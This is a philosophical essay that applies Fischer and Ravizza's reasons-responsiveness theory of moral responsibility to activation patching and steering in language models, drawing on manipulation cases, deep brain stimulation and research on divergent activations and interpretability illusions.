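In reply to the philosopher Michael Bratman, Fischer and Ravizza defend their position with two cases. In one, Mary has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants new preferences, including preferences about which of her desires should move her, and this leaves her strongly opposed to abortion. The new preferences respond to reasons. Mary would support abortion if she came to recognise a good reason to, but she does not recognise one. Fischer and Ravizza judge that she is not morally responsible for what she does as a result of the new preferences.

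Judith has always been peaceful. Scientists secretly implant in her an extremely strong but resistible desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend she has met for coffee. She would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so her mechanism passes the weak test of reactivity. Bratman thought Judith culpable for giving in. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe and say that she isn't even morally responsible. Her ignorance of the desire's origin doesn't fully explain their verdict, because they don't require people to know where everything in their reasoning came from.

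Judith is a lot like Fred, whose fear kept him from his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza count only Fred as responsible, though they admit that the distinction is subtle. They assume that Fred's phobia developed in a way that makes it plausible to call the mechanism his own, which they can't say of the mechanism in Judith's case.

Bratman imagined a neurosurgeon giving him a responsive set of preferences without his consent. He said we can criticise the surgeon and still think she has produced a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza disagree, but they concede that intuitions about manipulation are unstable and can depend on how someone tells the story. These cases are therefore a weak basis for conclusions about neural networks, about which most people have no settled intuitions.

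### Changing the mechanism and owning it

Mary's case supports two separate complaints. Her reasoning after the surgery may be a different mechanism from the one she had before, and it may not be her own, however well it responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza allow that Mary could still take responsibility for this reasoning and so make it her own, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting her new preferences. *Killing and letting die*, a later discussion of the theory, contrasts mechanisms that an agent recognises as her own with products of manipulation, bypassing or outside intrusion.

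Only the objection that the mechanism is different could undermine a test of responsiveness. In Todd and Tognazzini's statement of the theory, the tests for receptivity and reactivity specify the "same kind of mechanism", while ownership is a separate component of guidance control. If patching changes the mechanism, the patched run is not one of the scenarios that count. If the mechanism merely isn't the agent's own, the test can still be sound, as it is for Mary's new preferences. Ownership matters for holding the agent responsible.

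Mary's case also shows that a mechanism can be responsive and still be the wrong one to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether her support for abortion rights before the surgery was open to argument. Questioning her afterwards would show that her implanted preferences are open to argument, but her old ones might have been dogmatic. Similarly, the patched seller could react sensibly to leaks, blocked flues and cracked burners, and we would still learn nothing from this about the unpatched seller.

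The complaint about ownership is also awkward to apply to a language model. Fischer and Ravizza require responsible agents to see themselves in a certain way, roughly as fair targets for attitudes such as respect and resentment. The heater seller probably doesn't see itself this way. If it doesn't, its ordinary warnings fail the ownership condition just as its patched ones do, so the complaint is no reason to trust a prompt test more than a patch.

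The complaint that Judith doesn't own the mechanism behind her attack depends partly on the claim that the mechanism has changed. She presumably took responsibility for her ordinary practical reasoning long ago, so if the reasoning behind the attack were of the same kind, she would own that too. Bratman therefore pressed Fischer and Ravizza for a criterion for when mechanisms count as the same, which their theory lacks.

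### Prompts also come from outside

A defender of patching can point out that a prompt also changes activations from outside. Somebody at the shop typed the sentence about carbon monoxide, and that changed the seller's internal state, as a patch would. If outside interference were enough to change the mechanism, prompt tests would be useless, and so would asking the concertgoer about a ticket at a different price.

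The best reply is that the leak sentence and the patch enter the network by different routes. The sentence enters where all the seller's information enters, and the seller's own layers compute everything that follows, so they can take the rest of the notes into account. If the notes go on to say that a technician has since replaced the leaking part and tested the heater, the seller might discount the leak. A patch halfway up the network skips whatever part of this weighing the lower layers would have done at that position, so it literally bypasses part of the seller's mechanism. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which applies guidance control to people's control over machines, describes direct manipulation of the brain as one of several cases in which something bypasses the decision mechanism or leaves it too unresponsive.

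This reply needs more than the word "direct" to support it. Roskies (2015) observes in *Agency and intervention* that it is difficult to draw a principled line between direct and indirect interventions on the brain, because drugs are in some ways more direct than magnetic stimulation through the skull. Fischer and Ravizza list subliminal advertising alongside brain manipulation among the things absent from normal deliberation, even though advertising arrives through the eyes and ears. A prompt could work in the same way if, say, a string of nonsense characters pushed the seller towards "Yes". It seems better to ask whether an intervention skips the process of taking in and weighing a reason. Patches partway up the network skip some of that process, and a few prompts probably do too.

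### States the seller could have reached by itself

An experimenter could copy every activation in a layer from the run with the leak, instead of only one. From that layer on, every number in the computation of the reply's first word would be the same as in that run, and the logit difference would be exactly +3.0. It is hard to see how those layers could be running a different kind of mechanism.

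Fischer and Ravizza can answer that a mechanism's history matters as well as its present state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes theories of responsibility that consider only an agent's internal features from those that also consider causal history, and theirs is of the second kind. Even if Mary's new preferences exactly matched those of a woman who came to oppose abortion after years of thought, Fischer and Ravizza would excuse only Mary. But this answer is about ownership of the mechanism. Identical preferences respond to the same reasons in the same way, so a difference in their history doesn't show that a test of responsiveness has gone wrong.

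A stronger reply is that the test covers only part of the seller's mechanism, which runs from the notes to the answer. In the patched run, the lower layers still process notes about a scratched casing, and the patch discards their results. The run shows that the upper layers produce a warning once they are in the state that a leak causes. Only the source run, which was an ordinary prompt test, shows that a leak would put the seller into that state.

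The patched run also stops matching the source run after the first word. The lower layers compute the second word using their own earlier activations, which still come from notes about a scratched casing. A patch at a single word position doesn't match the source run even for the first word, because it mixes activations from two prompts.

### Brief interventions

A patch lasts only an instant and leaves everything afterwards to the seller, which one could offer as another defence of patching. But Mary's surgeon also operates once and then leaves her to reason unaided, and Fischer and Ravizza still think that what the surgeon put in changed the mechanism. They restrict this claim to *crucial* inputs. The patch on the heater seller recovered 0.88 of the natural change, so the copied activation nearly determined the reply by itself. Patches are usually judged by how much of the change they recover,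 and the more a patch recovers, the more it looks like a crucial input that someone has implanted.

However, Roskies describes a case in which a brief intervention seems harmless. Harry makes decisions normally, but damage has broken a circuit in his brain, so his decisions don't lead to action. A helpful neuroscientist monitors the input side of the break and, when the signal arrives, sends an electrical pulse to the output side. Harry then does what he decided to do. Roskies's intuition is that the pulse restores his agency and doesn't reduce his responsibility. She concludes that we should judge an intervention by what it does to a person's capacities, and shouldn't object to it just because it is an intervention.

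The pulse comes only if Harry has decided to act, so it carries his own decision across the gap. An ordinary patch delivers the signal for a leak whatever the notes contain, but an experimenter could design one more like Harry's pulse. Suppose the leak is in the notes and the seller registers it at the words "carbon monoxide", but the information never reaches the last word and the seller answers "No". The experimenter could try to carry the signal from those words to the last word within the same run. If the seller then gave a warning, that would suggest that a single broken connection was to blame. But the warning would come from a repaired seller, and the seller that answered the buyer still had the gap. Harry's case has the same limitation, because the neuroscientist giving him back the capacity to act on his decisions doesn't show that he had it before.

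### The anti-akrasia chip

If Roskies is right, an intervention that preserves or improves an agent's capacities should not worry us. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, gives a reason for doubt. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's better judgement, and an anti-akrasia chip is a device to prevent it. Ovenden describes an agent who acts intentionally, through a mechanism that responds suitably to reasons. The agent has taken responsibility for mechanisms of that kind, and so sees himself as the agent of the behaviour they produce. Yet intuitively he does not guide the action. Ovenden concludes that acting from a reasons-responsive mechanism for which one has taken responsibility is not enough for guidance control.

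An invented example shows the appeal of this view. A man on a diet judges that he shouldn't have a second slice of cake but is about to take one anyway. A chip in his brain detects the conflict and strengthens his desire to refuse. If his doctor had told him to eat more, he would have judged differently and the chip would have let him have the cake. He follows his reasons better with the chip, and he is glad to have it. It is still tempting to say that the chip, rather than the man, kept him from eating the cake.

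This case is harder to deal with than Mary's, because the man has accepted the chip and his behaviour responds to reasons. The equivalent for the heater seller would be a steering vector that switches on only when the network has detected a danger but is still likely to answer "No". The seller might then warn buyers of every danger in its notes. It would do very well on a test of responsiveness, but we could still wonder how far it was guiding its own behaviour.

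Ovenden assumes that having guidance control amounts to actually guiding an action, and a defender of Fischer and Ravizza could reject that. A defender could also count the chip as part of the agent. *The skill of self-control* makes a similar case for brain processes that work below the level of experience and help people keep their commitments. These processes are triggered when a motive conflicts with a commitment, and they serve to protect the commitment. They are therefore sensitive to the reasoning that led to it, so arguably they belong to the agent. The argument is about processes that people already have, but it seems to fit the dieter's chip as well.

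For the what-if reading, the only question may be whether the device was running when the agent acted. If the chip helped the man refuse the cake, it was part of the mechanism that produced the refusal, so a test of that refusal has to leave it on. If he refused without a chip, switching one on for the test changes the mechanism, even if it improves him.

### Asking a patient with the stimulator on and off

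Deep brain stimulation already lets doctors compare a patient's choices with and without an intervention. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends current through them, mainly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The current can also change what people want. Roskies describes Mr B., a 60-year-old with obsessive compulsive disorder, who had wide musical tastes until stimulation made him want to listen only to Johnny Cash. The preference disappeared when the stimulators stopped working. She thinks that many side effects of stimulation are a kind of brittleness, in which desires and beliefs stop adjusting to the rest of a person's mind as they normally would. We can object to this loss of responsiveness without deciding whether the desires are the patient's own.

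Stimulation can also change a choice without damaging the ability to choose. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) invent a patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. Her surgeons offer a simple operation to make her more comfortable, which would leave the cancer, or a harder one to try to remove it. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable. With the stimulator off, she feels able to face that operation. In both states she can understand, retain and weigh the information and communicate a decision, so she has the legal capacity to decide.

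Meier and D'Sa recommend asking patients like Ruth twice and consider five ways of handling a conflict:

- follow the answer she gives in the device's usual state
- follow the latest answer
- follow the earliest answer
- show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again
- change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states

They don't declare any of these the best, since that would mean taking sides on what an authentic self is. Showing Ruth her earlier reasons doesn't give her a neutral point of view, because the stimulator is either on or off while she reads them. They also don't assume that the answer she gives without stimulation is the real Ruth's. An implant can become part of someone's identity over time, and they think a patient's authentic preference may sometimes be the one expressed under stimulation.

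Choosing between a patient's answers is easier if the patient has capacity in only one state. Roskies, like Meier and D'Sa, discusses a Dutch patient whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic and mentally incompetent. Without it he was competent but bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. As far as Roskies can tell, nobody asked him to decide while he was manic.

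The comparison with networks is imperfect in ways that favour patching. A patch is copied from the same network's response to a real prompt, whereas the current in Ruth's brain doesn't copy anything her brain did in another situation. An experimenter can also run the heater seller twice from exactly the same starting point, but Ruth remembers the first consultation when she attends the second.

We can apply Fischer and Ravizza's condition without deciding which answer is the real Ruth's. Suppose she refused the harder operation with the stimulator on. To test whether her refusal was responsive to reasons, we should offer her better odds of survival with the stimulator still on. If we turn it off instead and she agrees to the operation, we learn that the stimulation made a difference, but not that better odds would have changed her mind. Getting the same answer in both states wouldn't tell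 us whether she was responsive to reasons either, just as we can't tell whether Jones was from the fact that he would have voted for Reagan with or without the computer's help.

Steering does not always put a different mechanism in the agent's place. If a shop sells its goods through a model with a steering vector permanently added, the vector helps produce every reply that buyers receive. Tests of those replies should leave the vector on, because removing it would change the mechanism. But if a model normally runs without a vector, a researcher who adds one in the laboratory does change the mechanism.

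## What makes a mechanism the same one in a neural network

Whether a steering vector changes the heater seller's mechanism depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Michael Bratman raised this question with Fischer and Ravizza about Judith, the peaceful woman with an implanted desire to be violent. He asked what they meant by her "manipulation mechanism", and argued that it could not be the way the desire actually moved her or the earlier process of implanting it. Presumably he thought that an implanted desire can move someone just as a natural one does, and that the implanting was over before Judith attacked her friend.

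Fischer and Ravizza called the question difficult but fair, and admitted that they had no "well worked-out theory" of how to tell mechanisms apart. They rely on divisions that seem intuitive and natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to judge the whole theory by how well it resolves puzzles about responsibility. This is reasonable for cases about voters and neurosurgeons, because many people sort those cases the same way. Everyday thinking about action doesn't involve activations in the middle layers of a language model, so patching and steering need a more explicit way to tell mechanisms apart.

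The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism suggests identifying the mechanism as the features of the agent that actually helped bring about the action, then asking how those features would respond to other reasons. This excludes Black's computer, which did nothing to bring about Jones's vote. It is less helpful with the heater seller, because every layer of the network helps produce every reply.

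### The agent as he actually was

In *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility* (2006), Carl Ginet proposed doing without mechanisms and asking instead about "the agent as he actually was". This means keeping all the dispositions the agent had at the time and ignoring any that he would have had if the backup device had stepped in. Jones as he actually was would have recognised good reasons to vote for Carter and acted on them, so we can conclude that he was responsive to reasons without identifying his mechanism.

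Fischer was open to the idea but doubted that it would remove the difficulty. We would still need a criterion for what belongs to the actual agent, to tell him apart from the versions of him in other scenarios. Fischer expected the old problems about mechanisms to return when anyone tried to state that criterion.

Suppose the heater seller's dispositions are the replies it would give to different notes. Without a patch, the logit difference is −2.0 when the notes mention the scratched casing and +3.0 when they mention the leak. If we leave the patch on permanently, the activation at the last word always comes from the run with the leak. The logit difference is then +2.4 with the scratched casing in the notes. With the leak in the notes it is still +3.0, because the patch replaces the activation with an identical copy. The leak now makes a difference of only 0.6, and the seller warns the buyer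 either way. On this description, the patched seller has lost most of the unpatched seller's responsiveness, so it is not the agent as it actually was.

But we could also say that the seller's dispositions are those of its upper layers, which turn any activation they receive into a reply. The patch doesn't change these dispositions, so the patched seller is the agent as it actually was, in an unusual state. Ginet's proposal therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on which dispositions we hold fixed.

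Steering separates the two descriptions less clearly. If the vector adds 5.1 to the logit difference whatever the notes contain, a permanently steered seller scores +3.1 without the leak and +8.1 with it. The leak still raises the score by 5.0, but it no longer determines whether the buyer is likely to get a warning.

An intervention on a network could mislead by supplying the disposition it is meant to test for. *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* (Hu, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a wizard has removed whatever property makes a glass fragile but restores it just before anything strikes the glass. The glass would break in every test, although it isn't fragile beforehand. If patching worked this way, the seller would warn buyers in every patched run but have no disposition to warn them without the patch.

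### McKenna's camera

Michael McKenna also prefers to attribute responsiveness to agents. In a 2013 argument that Hu reports, McKenna imagines a camera that can adjust to many kinds of light because it has a separate subsystem for each. If the mechanism is only the subsystem that was running when someone took a photograph, it isn't sensitive to changes in the light, because it works in only one kind. If the mechanism includes the other subsystems too, it is the whole camera. McKenna thinks the mechanisms behind human actions present the same choice. A narrowly defined mechanism responds to too few reasons to support responsibility, and a broadly defined one is "functionally equivalent to the agent".

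An agent-based theory has to explain how Jones can be responsive to reasons when he was bound to vote for Reagan, though it does not have to divide up the agent. One answer, which Hu finds in the work of Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, is that Black's device leaves Jones's ability to do otherwise intact and only prevents it from showing. This answer requires distinguishing Jones from the device, even though the device is inside his skull.

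We also can't decide whether a mechanism is still the agent's own by looking only at what is inside the agent. Cyr and Tognazzini discuss Yishai Cohen's principle that whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. They find it plausible, though they think Cohen argues for it too quickly. A patched activation is as much inside the network as any other activation, so we can't use the principle to decide whether to count it as the seller's.

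### Comparing runs of the heater seller

With a network, we can at least say exactly what stays the same from one run to the next. The simplest criterion is that two runs share a mechanism if they use the same weights and the same instructions from the shop. The agent is the trained model with those weights and instructions, so this criterion makes the mechanism identical to the agent, as McKenna predicted. Runs with the rewritten prompt, the patch or the steering vector all meet this criterion, and so do runs with a steering strength of 1,000 or a patch that fills an entire layer with random numbers.

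This criterion also gives the wrong answer about Jones. Black's computer might force Jones's vote by stimulating his neurons without altering the connections between them. If connections in a brain are like weights in a network, the forced vote would come from the same mechanism as the vote he actually cast. Fischer and Ravizza cannot accept this, because their whole treatment of Frankfurt's cases depends on the two mechanisms being different.

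At the other extreme, we could require the same activations. The rewritten prompt would then fail, because the words "carbon monoxide" change activations throughout the later part of the computation. A prompt that mentioned a dented casing instead of a scratched one would fail too. Almost nothing would pass except an exact repeat of the run, which gives the seller no new reason to respond to.

A less strict criterion is that the same components are active. These might be neurons, or attention heads, which move information between word positions. We could call a component active if switching it off would change the logit difference by more than 0.1. Suppose 40 components are active in the run with the scratched casing. In the run with the leak, 30 of these are active, along with 20 others that help to process information about gas. The rewritten prompt then fails this criterion, and the seller's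 mechanism is like the camera's subsystem, which works in only one kind of light.

We could let the prompt pass by accepting any component that is active for some prompt about second-hand goods, but the test might then exclude very little. A patch or steering vector would pass if it activated only those components. If each neuron helps represent many features, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, the accepted components may soon include nearly all neurons. The test also doesn't measure how strongly each component is active, so steering at a strength of 1,000 could pass even if it drove accepted neurons to levels that no prompt would produce.

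### The same algorithm

Another option is to require the same algorithm, such as the rule of warning buyers if there is a danger or a legal duty. The rewritten prompt passes if the seller answers by following that rule. A patch passes if what it copies works as the danger variable in the rule. Steering passes if v also works as that variable, but not if it merely makes the word "Yes" more likely. We could tell these apart by having the buyer ask whether the heater is safe, so that a warning would begin with "No". A vector for danger should then push the seller towards "No", while a vector for the word "Yes" should still push it towards "Yes".

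This criterion gives the right result for Jones, because the computer makes him vote for Reagan regardless of what he has learned about the candidates. It can also correctly reject a prompt test, because a seller that responds to the words "carbon monoxide" with a stock safety notice isn't applying the rule.

Identifying a mechanism by the rule it follows, rather than by its weights and neurons, also has a philosophical advantage. R. Jay Wallace objected that attending to mechanisms makes us lose sight of the person, who is the one responsible. In developing this objection, Hu distinguishes two kinds of mechanism. The first only enables the agent to respond to reasons, as certain nerve fibres enable someone to feel pain without feeling it themselves. The second responds to reasons on the agent's behalf, as a research group can solve a problem on behalf of its university. Hu thinks only the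 second kind keeps the close conceptual connection between responding to reasons and being responsible. Weights and neurons look more like the first kind, whereas a rule about danger and legal duty is at least stated in terms of the reasons themselves.

However, we can describe the seller's algorithm at many levels of detail. "Reply to the buyer" covers nearly everything the seller does, while a full list of its arithmetic operations brings back the problem with activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm to a suitable network. The evidence may also be circular, because researchers usually rely on interchange interventions to find out which algorithm a network follows, and it is disputed whether such interventions keep the mechanism fixed. To avoid this circularity, they need evidence from runs without interventions, such as Huang and colleagues'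 predictions about unpatched models.

### Activity within the natural range

Under the remaining criterion, a run passes if activity in the layers above the intervention stays within the range those layers show on ordinary prompts. The rewritten prompt passes easily, though a string of nonsense characters might not. A patch that copies an entire layer passes for the first word of the reply, because all the activity above that layer then matches the run with the leak. A patch at a single position may or may not pass, so the activity has to be measured. The same is true of steering, where the result probably depends on the strength. In the two-neuron example, a strength of 1.5 moved the average for safe goods to (4, 1), which is less worrying if some real products also produce (4, 1).

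The range depends on which prompts we use to define it. If the prompts are all about heaters with scratched casings, the range may exclude the leak. If they include anything anyone could type, the range may be so wide that a patched run could pass because it resembles the seller's response to a request for a poem.

Staying within the range also doesn't guarantee that the seller uses the same process as before. Fleeing a fire is natural for Fred, and a stock safety notice is natural for the seller, but neither has to come from the process that produced the behaviour we are judging. The criterion can therefore exclude processes the seller never uses on its own, but it can't detect a switch from one of its ordinary processes to another.

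| What must stay the same | Rewritten prompt | Patch | Steering at 1.5 | Steering at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and instructions | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Components active in the actual run | probably fails | probably fails | probably fails | probably fails |
| Components active for any second-hand goods | passes | passes if no others become active | passes if no others become active | could pass |
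| Algorithm | passes unless it triggers a stock notice | passes if the copy works as "danger" | passes if v works as "danger" | almost certainly fails |
| Natural range downstream | passes | needs measuring | needs measuring | almost certainly fails |
| Activations | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The most promising answer is to require both the same algorithm and activity within the natural range. The first requirement rules out a switch to the stock notice. The second rules out a seller that appears to follow the rule only because the intervention has activated a route it never normally uses. Together they allow an ordinary change to the prompt and exclude the most extreme interventions. A patch or a moderate steering vector could also pass if the evidence shows that it meets both requirements.

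But the experimenter has to choose how finely to describe the algorithm and which prompts count as ordinary, and should at least do so before the test. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a result can change whether the intervention passes by redefining the mechanism.

### Giving up the imagined scenarios

Carolina Sartorio avoids the problem in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a theory based on the actual sequence of events doesn't need mechanisms, because the actual causes of an action include more than people had realised, such as the absence of other reasons. On this view, the absence of a leak could be one cause of the seller's "No" about the scratched heater. The theory does not define responsiveness by imagined scenarios, so no mechanism has to stay fixed in them.

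Hu objects that this includes far too many causes. For example, someone who goes to work as usual does so partly because aliens have not attacked. Sartorio would count only the absences that are highly relevant to the agent's capacity to act for reasons, but Hu doubts that intuition can pick these out. He also thinks freedom depends partly on what someone would do in other circumstances, so an account of past causes alone is incomplete.

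Sartorio's account would be difficult to apply to the heater seller without reintroducing comparisons. To find out whether the absence of a leak helped cause the "No", we would naturally add a leak to the notes, or copy in its internal effects, and see what changed. We would then need to judge whether that comparison was fair to know how good our evidence was, even if comparisons were no longer part of the definition of responsibility.

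### Whether the answer depends on the claim

A third view is that whether an intervention keeps the mechanism fixed depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Satchel Grant and colleagues argue for something like this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, though they are writing about explanations of networks, not responsibility. In their view, an activation that no ordinary input would produce can undermine one claim but not another.

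A example with two neurons illustrates their reasoning. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the next layer uses only the sum of the two. An experimenter adds 2 to the first neuron and subtracts 2 from the second, which gives (5, −1). The sum is still 4, so nothing changes in the layers above, and the edit doesn't invalidate a claim about the network's output. But the first neuron now contributes 5 to the sum instead of 3, so using this run to measure its normal contribution would give the wrong answer.

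Grant and colleagues conclude that no complete list of harmless changes can exist without treating some scientific claims as more important than others. A researcher might make such a change on purpose, to check that the network ignores the difference between two neurons. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to identify the harmful changes for every claim, which leaves them in much the same position as Fischer and Ravizza.

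If the copied activation amounts to registering the leak, the patch doesn't undermine the claim that the heater seller would produce a warning once the leak had registered. But the patch can't support the claim that the seller would notice a leak mentioned in its notes. These claims correspond roughly to reactivity and receptivity, so the patch may hold enough fixed to test the first part of guidance control but not the second.

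It is less clear that Fischer and Ravizza could let the mechanism depend on the claim. Suppose a buyer complains that a shop's reply left out a warning. If everyone could choose a mechanism to suit their question, the shop and the buyer might reach opposite verdicts on the same reply and both be right. As Cyr and Tognazzini describe the theory, responsibility depends wholly on facts about how the action actually came about, and those facts don't change with the interests of the person asking.

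The theory is compatible with a more limited kind of relativity. The mechanism that matters is the whole process that led from the seller's notes to the reply we are judging. An experiment may examine only part of that process, and which changes would invalidate the result then depends on the claim being tested. A mechanic can test a car's brakes on a bench without the engine, but the result isn't evidence that the car will start.

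Guidance control still requires weak reactivity, which means that in at least one scenario the same kind of mechanism both recognises a reason and acts on it. A prompt test may show that the seller registers the leak, and a separate patched run may show that some internal state produces a warning, but together they establish weak reactivity only if the state is the same in both. A patch copied from the run with the leak meets this condition, but only at the position where the experimenter inserts it. Steering meets it only if adding v puts the seller into much the same state as a leak would.

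## Whether patched activations are ones the network could produce itself

A steered heater seller can be in much the same state as one that has read about a leak only if its activations resemble ones that some prompt would produce. Experiments that swap part of an activation rely on the same assumption. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues report that researchers often leave this assumption untested, even when they multiply a feature by as much as 15, so they test it themselves. They call an altered activation divergent if it falls outside the natural distribution, the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce.

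### Mixing two natural activations

Grant and colleagues begin with a short proof. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and every activation it produces for dangerous goods lies on or inside a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre of the circle, one natural activation is (r, 0) and another is (0, r). An experimenter patches the first neuron's value from the first activation into the second, which gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

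√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

The patched activation is well outside the circle, although both of its numbers came from natural activations. Many other pairs would give a point inside the circle, so a single patch may be harmless, but an experimenter who patches enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside it. Grant and colleagues show that the only convex regions without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any natural value of one neuron can occur with any natural value of another.

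Copying a whole activation avoids the problem at that word position. But the patch still mixes activations from two prompts, so the layer as a whole can be in a state that no prompt would produce.

### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues then looked for divergence in real language models, using three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two average activations, as our steering vector does at a strength of 1. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts.
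- **Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks that break an activation into a small number of features and then rebuild it. They rebuilt 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model.
- **Distributed alignment search** swaps a trained set of coordinates. They examined 1,000 swaps in a Llama-based model with 7 billion weights.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud would have to travel, on average, to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. The result for autoencoders is perhaps the most surprising, because a rebuilt activation is supposed to match the original. Grant and colleagues stress that this shows only that divergence is common, and that the methods and the claims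 based on them may still be sound.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence does not undermine a claim about a model's answers if the later computation ignores it, as with the earlier edit that left the sum of two neurons unchanged. The same can be true of a swap. Suppose a layer's two neurons always rise and fall together, its natural activations for dangerous goods include (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the later layers' output depends only on whether the second neuron is positive. Replacing the second value of (3, 3) with that of (1, 1) gives (3, 1). No prompt produces this combination, but the answer stays the same because the second neuron is still positive.

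Pernicious divergence can open a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four neurons, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units in the next layer:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network's score is the sum of the three units. For the heater seller, we can let a positive score mean a warning and a score of zero mean a sale without one. Subtracting the average activation for the two safe products from the average for the two dangerous ones gives a steering vector of (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

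| Product | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dangerous, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

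Steering produces a warning for both safe products. For the first, the warning comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. For the second, it comes from unit 1, which also produces warnings for one of the dangerous products. The experimenter can't distinguish the two cases by looking at the output. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activation back among the natural ones for its class, unit 3 became inactive and the network no longer changed its answer.

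An intervention can also cause a change that appears only in contexts the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues extended the network to choose among three answers and use an extra number from the context. The three answers might be to warn the buyer, to sell without a warning and to refuse the sale. When the extra number is 0, the first steered product still gets a warning. When it is 0.9, unit 3 raises the score for refusal to 0.4, above the 0.25 for the other two answers. Without steering, refusal would have scored −0.1 in the same context. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number is 0 would miss this change and report a success. Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts but accept that nobody can test them all.

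### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing how distributed alignment search trains its rotation. The usual training rewards only the correct answer after a swap. They added a second term, an auxiliary loss, which penalises a swapped activation for being far from a natural target. For a swap that should produce "danger, no legal duty", the target is the average of natural activations from prompts with a danger and no legal duty. A weight, ε, sets the importance of the new term:

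total loss = loss on the answer + ε × distance from the natural target

In the 7-billion-weight model, small values of ε reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the new term that uses only the coordinates thought to encode the variables, on artificial data with ten classes. Divergence, measured by earth mover's distance, was 0.032 after training on the answer alone and 0.007 after training on the new term alone. Both methods were over 99% accurate, but training on the new term transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on those classes tended to be lower when divergence was higher.

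The loss reduces all kinds of divergence and does not specifically target the pernicious kind. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence lowers the risk of opening a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it. They tested the second version only in simple artificial settings. Using an average as the target also creates a problem. In the four-neuron example, the average activation for the two dangerous products is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of zero, so a patch that hit this target exactly would not produce a warning.

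### A patch that worked through a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown how a trained patch could succeed through a hidden pathway. The patch combined two directions in activation space, one "disconnected" and one "dormant", much as in the earlier example where swapping in "metal" also pushed the seller towards "Yes". The two prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but the difference has no effect on later layers. A change along the dormant direction would affect later layers, but the prompts don't differ there.

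Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which always equals x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the diagonal between the first two values, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x, but the third value is still 1.

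Makelov and colleagues also looked for such a patch in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to answer "Mary". The model needs information about which name came first. Earlier research had found that one block of neurons contributed little to this, but alignment search still found a direction there. Patching along it reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 46.7% on average. Copying the whole block's activation instead increased the difference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

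They did not conclude that patches of this kind are useless. In the main activation, which each layer updates and passes on, patching along a trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, reversing the preference on average. After the same removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

### The reply to Makelov

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the claim that such patches are illusions. They argued that the search had found nothing, because patching the block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right without patching. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task like this, so moving the logit difference halfway is significant even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues replied that, by that measure,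 lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also counts as a reduction of about 50%.

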